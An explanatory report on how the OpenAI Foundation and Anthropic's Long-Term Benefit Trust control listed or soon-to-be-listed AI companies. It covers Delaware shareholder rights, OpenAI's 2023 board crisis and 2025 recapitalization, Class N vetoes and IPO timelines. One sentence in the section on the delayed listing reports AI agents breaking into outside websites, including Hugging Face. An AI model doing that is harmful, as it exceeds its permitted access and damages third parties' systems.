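# Nonprofit control of a listed AI company and the rights of its public shareholders

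## What rights come with a share, and how can a nonprofit hold control?

When a nonprofit controls a listed company, a body with a public purpose and no investors of its own chooses the directors of a business whose shares anyone can buy. Two of the largest AI developers have a version of this arrangement. The OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation"), a nonprofit, appoints the board of OpenAI Group, the company behind ChatGPT. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a trust picks most of the directors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and OpenAI Group has taken the first step towards a listing. A public shareholder, meaning someone who buys the listed shares and belongs to neither the controlling body nor the founders, has less say in these companies than shareholders usually have. Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the rights that a share normally carries.

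### What an ordinary share carries

A shareholder's rights come mostly from the state's corporation statute and from the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state (called a "certificate of incorporation" in Delaware). The Delaware Code requires a company with several classes of shares to set out the powers and rights of each class in its charter. Many of the statute's rules are defaults that a charter can replace.

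The board of directors runs the company under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, and shareholders influence the company mainly by electing the board. Under *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, the company holds an annual meeting to elect directors, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. If the company fails to hold the meeting, any shareholder can, after a waiting period, ask the Court of Chancery (Delaware's business court) to order one. Holders of a majority of the shares that vote for directors can normally also remove a director between elections without giving a reason.

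Shareholders also vote on a few decisions that would change the company itself. A charter amendment, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, begins with a board resolution and then generally needs a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. A merger follows the same two steps under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, and a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets needs the same majority under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. Because the majority is of outstanding shares, not voting has the same effect as voting no. A company that survives a merger can skip its own shareholders' vote if its charter and existing shares stay the same and it issues new shares equal to no more than 20% of its common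 stock.

The board must approve a merger or an amendment before shareholders vote on it, so shareholders can reject a proposal but cannot initiate one. Whoever picks the board therefore decides which of these proposals reach shareholders.

Dividends depend even more on the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, directors "may declare" them, and ordinary shareholders have no vote. The statute limits only how much the board can pay. Dividends come out of surplus, which is net assets minus the amount the company's books assign to capital. A company with $10 million of assets, $6 million of debts and $1 million of capital has a surplus of $3 million, and its board could lawfully pay out all of that or none of it. A company without a surplus can still pay dividends from its net profits of the current or previous financial year.

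A shareholder can also inspect the company's records, but only for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. The request must be in writing and under oath, and must describe the records with reasonable precision. The right covers board minutes, materials that directors received for their decisions, three years of annual financial statements and questionnaires on directors' independence. To get internal emails or other records outside this list, a shareholder usually has to show the court a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential.

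Shareholders often use such records to prepare a lawsuit, since they can sue directors who breach their duties. They can also sell their shares, which are transferable personal property. For a small shareholder, selling is often the only remedy that doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

### Separating votes from money

A Delaware charter can separate these rights. It can create classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights, and set each class's economic rights (its claim on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale or liquidation) separately. It can also let only one class elect some or all directors, in which case only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A control share is one whose voting power, often to elect directors, far exceeds its economic rights.

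An invented company, Tern, has 100 ordinary shares and one control share. The control share elects all five directors but receives no dividends and no proceeds if the company is sold. All of that money goes to the ordinary shares in equal amounts. On every matter except electing directors, each of the 101 shares has one vote.

At the annual meeting, all 100 ordinary shareholders want a new board, but the holder of the control share wants to keep the current one. Only the control share carries a vote on directors, so the current board stays. An investor who had bought every ordinary share could not replace it either.

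The board then declares a dividend of $1,000. Each ordinary share receives $10, and the control share receives nothing. If the directors had spent the $1,000 on research instead, the ordinary shareholders would have received no dividend and could not have voted the directors out.

Suppose a bidder offers $50,000 for the whole company, or $500 for each ordinary share. The ordinary shareholders cannot force a sale, because a merger goes to a vote only if the board approves it. If the board does approve it, the merger needs 51 of the 101 votes, so 51 ordinary shares can block it.

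They also cannot remove the control share by amending the charter. The board would have to propose the amendment, and Delaware law gives a separate vote to any class whose powers, preferences or special rights an amendment would harm, even if that class otherwise has no votes. The control share is the only share in its class, so its holder can block the amendment alone. The same rule protects ordinary shareholders, since an amendment to halve their shares' claim on dividends would need the consent of 51 of the 100 ordinary shares.

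That protection does not cover every right a shareholder has. Fox Corporation, the American television company, has Class B shares with one vote each and Class A shares that vote only when the charter or the statute gives them a vote. In a case about Fox's charter, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the ability to sue directors or officers for breaches of the duty of care is an attribute of the stock, but not a power, preference or special right of the Class A shares. A charter amendment can therefore take away some grounds for suing without a separate vote of the class that loses them.

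### Who can hold the control share

Founders and their families have long held shares of this kind. A nonprofit can hold one too, but it is an unusual shareholder because nobody owns it. It can charge for its work and own a profitable business, but it has to use what it earns for its stated purpose and cannot distribute the profit to the people who run it. Under the Delaware Code, a nonprofit without shares has "members" instead of stockholders, and it may have no voting members. If it has none, its governing body decides alone, even on whether to dissolve the organisation. An investor who dislikes how that body votes its control share cannot buy shares in the nonprofit or contest a seat on its board.

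"Foundation" is a looser term. Here it means a nonprofit that uses its own assets for grants and other charitable work, and that may also control a company. A trust is a different legal form, in which trustees hold property under binding instructions, usually for particular people who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of particular people. Anthropic organised its trust this way under Delaware common law, according to the company's description as quoted by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

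The public benefit corporation (PBC) is different from both of these forms. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs, which are for-profit companies with shareholders. A PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic's stated purpose, as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The PBC form changes what directors must consider, but the charter still determines which shares elect them. Investors would therefore control a PBC with only ordinary shares, as they would any other such company.

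Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care on behalf of someone else or of a purpose. A controlling shareholder can owe one as well, and here Delaware's definition suits the split between votes and money rather well. A person counts as a controlling stockholder, for the part of the statute that governs conflicts of interest, by meeting any one of these tests:

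1. The person owns or controls a majority of the votes in the election of directors generally, or in the election of those directors who together command the board.
2. The person has a right, by contract or otherwise, to bring about the election of a board majority of its own choosing.
3. The person has at least a third of the votes for directors, plus authority over the running of the business, and the two together amount to the power of a majority holder.

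None of the tests depends on how much of the company's value the person owns. Tern's control share meets the first test even though it carries no right to any of Tern's profits. Under the same provisions, a controlling stockholder does not owe damages for carelessness but can owe them for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit.

### A foundation with equity, and a trust without

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its board. It appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *November update*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the Foundation's right to appoint directors is exclusive but its right to remove them is not. The Foundation also held 26% of the company's equity when the restructuring was completed in October 2025. OpenAI valued that stake at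 about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the company. Microsoft held slightly more, roughly 27%, but appoints no directors. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, with a majority to follow later. By the time of the listing it elected four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders also have special voting power through a single share they hold together, which carries 50.1% of the vote.

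OpenAI's arrangement is like one in which Tern's nonprofit holds both the control share and 26 of the 100 ordinary shares. That nonprofit would receive $260 of a $1,000 dividend. Anthropic's trust would receive nothing from a dividend of any size.

The two designs reflect opposite views of how a financial stake affects a guardian. OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake as an advantage because it ties the Foundation's resources to the value the company creates. The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to care about the share price, since the Foundation bears about a quarter of any loss that a costly decision inflicts on shareholders. But a charity whose grants depend on one company's shares may hesitate to hold that company back. Trustees with no stake do not have this conflict, but they also lose nothing when the share price falls, so public shareholders cannot count on a shared interest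 to protect them.

### How a company comes to be listed

Companies first sell shares to the public through an initial public offering (IPO). A company usually begins by sending a draft registration statement, on Form S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It can do this confidentially, so that the SEC's review begins before competitors and investors see the document. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft and had not yet set a price or a number of shares. It said the filing gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review.

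The company next files a public S-1, which sets out its finances, its risks and the rights of each class of shares. It amends the filing as it settles the terms of the offering. Anthropic filed an amended version on 2 November and gave a price range of $70 to $78 on 10 November. Late on 18 November it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares from 825 million to about 980 million. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

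Most members of the public pay the exchange price, which can differ from the offer price. The first trade took place at $111.50, about 34% above the offer price. None of that difference went to Anthropic, because buyers pay other investors once trading starts. Of the 980 million shares in the offering, around 956 million were new, and these brought the company approximately $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Existing shareholders sold the rest and kept the proceeds.

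Earlier investors usually cannot all sell at once. Lock-up agreements bar most of Anthropic's existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company for up to a year. But The Tech Portal counted about 3.6 billion shares whose owners could sell sooner. OpenAI Group submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026 and had not listed by early December.

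## Why does a nonprofit control OpenAI, and how have investors changed the terms?

A nonprofit controls OpenAI Group because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When donations fell short, it added a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI's need for capital has grown ever since, so its history is a good test of whether a nonprofit's formal control holds when its business has to raise money.

### A charity with no owners

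Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several colleagues founded OpenAI in December 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company, and the founders did not want a business that answered to shareholders to build AGI first. This account of their motives comes from *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees collected the founders' early statements. In one statement from 2015, Altman suggested an early version of OpenAI's later compromise, in which a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the people working on it received startup-like pay if it succeeded.

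OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes its founding certificate. The certificate says OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to open-source that technology "when applicable". It rules out private gain and irrevocably dedicates the organisation's property to its purposes. If OpenAI dissolved, any assets left after its debts were paid would go to another charity or to a government for public use. OpenAI had no stock for its founders or donors to sell.

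The certificate says that the corporation has no members, but the bylaws in the same filing make the directors its members for as long as they serve. Either way, the directors elected one another each year, and a majority of them could remove any director, with or without cause, by written consent and without a meeting.

OpenAI later rewrote its purpose, and by 2025 its articles gave the aim as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", while still ruling out private gain. This aim is an outcome for the world, and building AGI is only one possible way to reach it. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the corporate charter, also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project has similar values and comes close to AGI first. An ordinary investor would lose heavily if OpenAI did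 this.

### Investors arrive, with a ceiling on their returns

Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million. By 2019, OpenAI had concluded that the most capable AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need billions of dollars. As a nonprofit, it could borrow or accept gifts, but it could not sell investors a stake. Altman later said OpenAI needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

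OpenAI responded by creating a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the partnership agreed in advance to a maximum return. OpenAI capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

When TechCrunch reported the change, it gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment and could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake produced $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If it produced $200 million, the investor would keep all of it because the total is below the cap.

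The cap would therefore cost investors money only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale. It was designed for that case, because OpenAI expected that a company that built AGI could create far more value than any existing business. But the cap also meant that the nonprofit's financial claim would be worth little in practice for years. TechCrunch reported worries at the time that OpenAI might end up no different from other AI start-ups.

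The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap on investors' profits would rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At that rate, the cap would double in just under four years and grow sixfold in ten. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post appeared.

OpenAI added other safeguards besides the cap. Investors and employees signed agreements that the partnership's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions on payouts. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its most important investor, excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use.

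Altman testified to Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit fully controlled the business and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity rather than investors. Six months later, the nonprofit's directors used that control to fire him as CEO.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outside directors. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned the same day. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board.

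The four directors could legally act alone because they were a majority of the board, and under rules like those in the 2017 bylaws, a majority could remove a fellow director without giving a reason. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat or vote, and it reportedly learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement. On that first day, the structure worked as Altman had described it to Congress.

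Over the following weekend, the directors learned that OpenAI's employees and Microsoft limited their control of the company. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. Besides loyalty, many had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology, so it could plausibly have continued the work itself.

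The threat worked because a charity cannot make its staff stay. If the directors had refused to give in, they might have kept full legal control of an organisation with few people left in it. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return.

Nobody had the legal power to remove the directors who had dismissed Altman, so their departure had to be negotiated. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

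The nonprofit kept the same formal powers after the crisis. But its directors, and everyone who might later serve on the board, had learned how damaging it could be to use those powers against the chief executive.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI set out to turn the nonprofit into a wealthy charity without control over AI development. The partnership's successor would become a public benefit corporation that would, in OpenAI's words, "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in this company and hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

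OpenAI wanted this change because investors were asking for a simpler capital structure and the sums involved had become too large for the 2019 arrangements. Altman later argued that capped returns made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did. If several companies build the technology, capping returns at only one of them does little to spread the gains and makes that company a worse investment than its rivals.

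Investors also had financial leverage, although they could not outvote the nonprofit. OpenAI reportedly gave investors in its two most recent funding rounds the right to take money back if it did not end nonprofit control by certain deadlines. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* put the amount at risk at $26.6 billion plus interest.

In April 2025 *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI as a charity, to stop the plan. It argued that the plan would reverse the order of OpenAI's duties. The nonprofit's directors had to put the charitable purpose first even if the business never made a profit, whereas the new company's directors would only have to balance its purpose against shareholders' interests.

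The letter's most practical objection was that the plan would weaken enforcement of the mission. While the nonprofit was in control, the attorneys general could sue if its directors neglected the mission. Under the plan, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and purpose, and they have a financial reason to favour profit. The signatories also argued that a charity may not lawfully take a step that clearly threatens its purpose, and that giving up control was such a step.

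They wrote that no payment could make up for the loss, because the nonprofit's aim was to make AGI benefit humanity and no grant programme could serve that aim as well as control of a leading AI company. This is a strong argument if control works in practice. But they defended the structure mainly by pointing to its formal terms, and the events of November 2023 had already given reason to doubt how effective those terms were under pressure.

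OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still planned to remove the cap on investors' returns. Obsolete noted that OpenAI did not appear to have explicitly addressed what would happen to the investors' right to take their money back.

### What each side received in October 2025

OpenAI completed its recapitalization, an exchange of old financial claims for new ones, on 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had first spent nearly a year in talks with the two attorneys general and had made several changes as a result. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group.

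| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit | The new company, without the nonprofit | The Foundation, by appointing the company's board |
| Limit on investors' returns | A cap for each investor, 100 times the investment in the first round | Reportedly none | None |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares in the company | 26% of the equity, and more if the company reaches a valuation milestone |

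Investors gained ordinary equity with uncapped returns. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* points out that removing the cap also opened the way to a listing. Shares with returns capped at different multiples, depending on when their first owner invested, would be awkward to trade on an exchange, and uniform shares are much easier to price.

The Foundation kept control and received a stake that it could value immediately. In return, it gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. The Foundation also promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for technical work to make AI safer and society more resilient to it.

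Suppose investors' combined caps had been $1 trillion, leaving aside the extra shares that the Foundation may receive at the milestone. If OpenAI eventually produced $500 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement, while its 26% stake gives it $130 billion. If OpenAI produced $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get $780 billion from its stake, compared with $2 trillion under the old arrangement. Both arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI produces about $1.35 trillion.

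The exchange therefore leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes a very valuable company, but worse off if it becomes the almost limitlessly profitable one that the caps were written for. OpenAI has never published enough about its individual caps to calculate the value above which the Foundation is worse off. But the exchange moved the most extreme gains from a charity to shareholders, who would include people who buy shares in a listing.

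### Has control held?

This history can be read as a series of wins for investors. The nonprofit accepted investors when donations ran short. Its directors dismissed a chief executive whom employees and Microsoft wanted to keep, and most of those directors lost their seats within a week. When the caps on investors' returns became an obstacle to larger investments, OpenAI removed them. Each time, the nonprofit kept its formal powers but had less money or fewer people willing to use those powers against the business.

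*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a critical analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that four of the eight board members plausibly do not qualify as independent, although OpenAI Group has determined that they do. If the analysis is right, the board that is supposed to restrain the business includes people with ties to it.

People who think the nonprofit's control survived can point out that the Foundation still appoints the board, despite strong pressure in 2025 to end that control. OpenAI's leadership had proposed ending it, and investors reportedly had a $26.6 billion claim that depended on its ending.

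In March 2026, five months after the recapitalization, investors put $122 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). This is further evidence that investors will let a nonprofit choose the directors, at least once their returns are uncapped. They may trust the Foundation, or they may expect it never to oppose the business on anything important, and the size of the investment doesn't show which.

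OpenAI's financial terms have moved towards investors whenever it needed a lot of money, but the nonprofit has kept the right to choose the board. The nonprofit's own leaders were ready to give up that right in 2024. They kept it after outsiders objected and two state officials with authority over the charity became involved, which suggests that formal control is safest when somebody outside the company can insist on it. There is no publicly known case since October 2025 of the Foundation overruling OpenAI Group on a decision that would cost shareholders a lot, so the new arrangement has not yet been tested as the old one was in 2023.

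### The delayed listing

OpenAI announced its draft filing on 8 June 2026 in a statement of only a few sentences, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). The company expected the news to leak, had not chosen a date, and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it remained private.

OpenAI's executives then pushed back their expected listing date in stages. Two days after the announcement, PYMNTS wrote that Altman had reportedly told employees to expect an IPO within the next year (*OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

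In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety. AI agents had recently broken into outside websites, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman also tied the delay to nonprofit control, saying OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

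This is weak evidence that the structure restrained the business. The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. A leading consideration then was that shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX had jumped and then fallen quickly after its listing. Shareholders would also want to wait for a calmer market. A delay that clearly cost shareholders money and that OpenAI's executives opposed would be stronger evidence.

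While OpenAI remained private, it had to raise money from private investors, which became harder in the autumn. It had sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion as some investors reduced their commitments, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). On 4 November, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he expected the company to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

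Two days later OpenAI had about $11 billion in hand at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, still about 47% above the one in March, Bloomberg's sources said. CNBC soon reported $15 billion, a figure that Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* relayed, but The Information still reported only $11 billion at the start of December.

The round had not closed by 1 December, and OpenAI was working towards a listing in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The article also gives an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for OpenAI's latest quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic. A company that loses money at this rate has to keep returning to investors, who can ask for better terms each time.

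OpenAI's priorities were already shifting before it had any public shareholders. On 3 December, Brockman sent employees a memo about the scrutiny that comes with being a public company. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, OpenAI replaced weekly users as its guiding measure with "time-discounted revenue", which values money earned sooner more than money earned later. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build a new capability for paying customers before it could offer it to everyone. He told staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but to resist those that got in the way of the mission.

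The memo came as growth appeared to stall. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a short period's sales projected over a full year) had stayed near $50 billion since the end of September, about 20% below an internal target. The Information expected OpenAI to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), which relays both reports, noted on 5 December that OpenAI still had not set a date for its listing.

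## What does the OpenAI Foundation decide, and what is left for other shareholders to vote on?

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation already reserves the company's most important shareholder votes for the Foundation. OpenAI filed the certificate on 28 October 2025, the day it completed the recapitalization. The main limits on the company also appear, partly word for word, in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed in return not to object to the recapitalization. OpenAI Group will probably amend its certificate before it lists, as American companies usually do, so its S-1 may describe different terms. Several of the changes it might want would need the Foundation's consent.

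### What each class of shares votes on

OpenAI Group's common stock comes in Class A, Class B and Class N. The Foundation holds the Class N stock, which works much like Tern's control share. (Anthropic's Class N is nearly the opposite, since those shares have no votes and business partners hold most of them.)

OpenAI's Class N stock lets the Foundation appoint the company's directors and veto six kinds of corporate action. These powers last as long as the Foundation holds the stock, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give it up. They do not depend on the Foundation's 26% stake, which is ordinary equity, so the Foundation could own much less of the company and still choose every director.

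Class B's voting rights are less clear. The Foundation can veto new shares that vote on directors, and the memorandum mentions Class B only as an exception to that veto. Class B would not need an exception if it had no vote on directors, so it probably has some kind of vote on them. Because the Foundation alone appoints directors, that vote may be on removing them, or it may begin only if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock.

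Class A shares probably carry no vote in the election of directors. The memorandum does not mention them, but if they did carry that vote, OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent every time it issued more of them, which would be awkward for a company that raises money so often. On other matters that go to shareholders, Delaware's default of one vote per share applies unless the certificate of incorporation replaces it.

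The certificate also provides for preferred stock, whose holders are usually entitled to be paid before common shareholders. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post from a firm that registers companies, OpenAI Group may issue up to about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, with the preferred shares divided into several series. OpenAI writes that all its equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock". This leaves out the differences in votes, though it may fairly describe how holders share in the company's growth. OpenAI has not announced which class it would list.

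### What needs the Foundation's consent

Protective provisions are charter clauses that forbid named corporate acts without the consent of one class of shareholders. Under those attached to OpenAI's Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, the rules that a board adopts for its own work;
2. amend the article of the certificate that states its mission;
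3. agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event", or a sale of material assets of the company and its subsidiaries taken as a whole;
4. issue more Class N shares;
5. issue or create shares that vote in the election of directors, or give existing shares that vote, except for certain Class B shares;
6. change the certificate or the bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

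In the charters of venture-backed companies, a Deemed Liquidation Event is usually a takeover or a sale of most of the business, after which the investors receive money as if the company had closed down. The Foundation can therefore refuse a sale of OpenAI Group.

The Foundation's vetoes over new Class N shares and other shares that vote on directors protect its power to appoint the board. Without them, OpenAI Group could weaken that power without formally removing it, either by selling more Class N shares to someone else or by creating a new class with a hundred votes per share in director elections.

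The exception for Class B leaves a gap in this protection. OpenAI Group can authorise any number of additional Class B shares without the Foundation's consent, although they carry no votes until it issues them. It can also issue Class B shares without consent "in connection with any acquisition transaction or similar transaction". If it paid for another company with Class B shares, the sellers would receive whatever vote on directors those shares carry.

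The Foundation would still have some control over the purchase, because it appoints the board that would have to approve it. But the memorandum does not define a "similar transaction", and a broad reading would widen the gap in the Foundation's control. A public offering is hard to describe as an acquisition, so OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's consent to sell the public any new shares that carry a vote on directors.

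The last veto covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Delaware's separate class vote applies to charter amendments, but a company can sometimes change the rights of a class through a merger instead. The Foundation's veto covers both. It does not cover a change that affects every class equally, such as a rule about which court hears shareholders' lawsuits.

The six vetoes let the Foundation block certain actions but not order OpenAI Group to take any. They do not cover borrowing, budgets, prices, the choice of chief executive or ordinary sales of shares that carry no vote on directors. The Foundation influences these matters through its choice of directors. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit could manage the business directly, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the new arrangement "a significant downgrade" from that.

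An ordinary sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI Group but not its power to appoint every director. Suppose the company has 900 ordinary shares and the Foundation owns 234 of them, or 26%. The company then sells 100 new shares to the public, equal to 10% of the enlarged company. The Foundation now owns 234 of 1,000 shares, or 23.4%, so it gets a smaller part of any dividend and of the ordinary votes. If the new shares sell at a fair price, its stake keeps its value because the company now also has the buyers' money.

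The Foundation's stake has probably been diluted already. If the $852 billion valuation in March 2026 included the $122 billion that investors put in, the new shares made up about 14% of the company and would have reduced a 26% stake to around 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

### Who can remove a director, and who fills the seat

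The California memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The same difference appears in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This difference in wording reflects a right of the other shareholders.

Other shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, which cites Article V of the certificate of incorporation. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The host Rob Wiblin also described the two-thirds rule in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the statement. Whitmer said only that the Foundation's right to dismiss directors was not exclusive. He drew on the statement in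 the interview, so the two accounts probably rest on the same reading of the certificate, though that reading is fairly specific. OpenAI's description of its structure mentions only the Foundation's power to replace directors at any time.

This right goes beyond Delaware's ordinary rule, under which only the class that elects a director can remove that director without cause. OpenAI Group could eliminate the right by amendment with the necessary votes and consents.

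If shareholders remove a director, the Foundation chooses the replacement, because it alone can appoint directors. Neither the California memorandum nor the Delaware announcement bars it from reappointing a director shareholders have just removed, though doing so would bring it into open conflict with the holders of two-thirds of the votes.

Suppose an activist fund buys 400 of the 1,000 ordinary shares in the example, while the Foundation holds 234 and other investors hold 366. Assume that each ordinary share has one vote on removing directors, and that removal needs two-thirds of all ordinary shares. In many listed companies, a 40% holder could win an election for the whole board because many small shareholders never vote, but at OpenAI Group the fund cannot elect any directors.

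The fund needs 667 votes to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. It has 400, so it needs the votes of 267 of the other investors' 366 shares, or about 73% of them. If it succeeds on a board of nine, it can remove three directors within twelve months, and the Foundation then appoints their successors. The fund can try again a year later, but the Foundation can fill those seats too, so the fund gets a director of its own only if the Foundation chooses to appoint one.

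The fund would still have influence over other decisions. If a merger needs a majority of the 1,000 shares and the fund opposes it, 501 of the remaining 600 shares have to vote in favour. With 40% of the shares, the fund could also block the removal of a director, which takes two-thirds, because the other shareholders hold only 60%. These are powers to block, like the Foundation's vetoes, and would frustrate a fund that wants OpenAI Group to change direction.

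The Foundation's ordinary shares help it protect directors from removal. When it holds 26% of the votes, its opponents need about 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director. At 23.4% they need 87%, and if the stake fell to 10% they would need 74%. Dilution therefore does not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but it gradually makes it easier for other shareholders to remove them.

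In October 2025, the Foundation and Microsoft together held about 53% of OpenAI. Other investors held the remaining 47%, far short of the two-thirds needed to remove a director, so they could not have removed one whom the Foundation supported unless Microsoft joined them.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use this right against directors who care too much about the mission. The voting arithmetic makes a successful campaign unlikely for now, but a director may become more cautious just from knowing that large investors are unhappy. The Foundation can also remove a director more easily, because it needs only a vote of its own board, while the other shareholders need a shareholder vote. The S-1 should show whether they could call a meeting themselves or would have to wait for the annual one.

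### Two boards with nearly the same members

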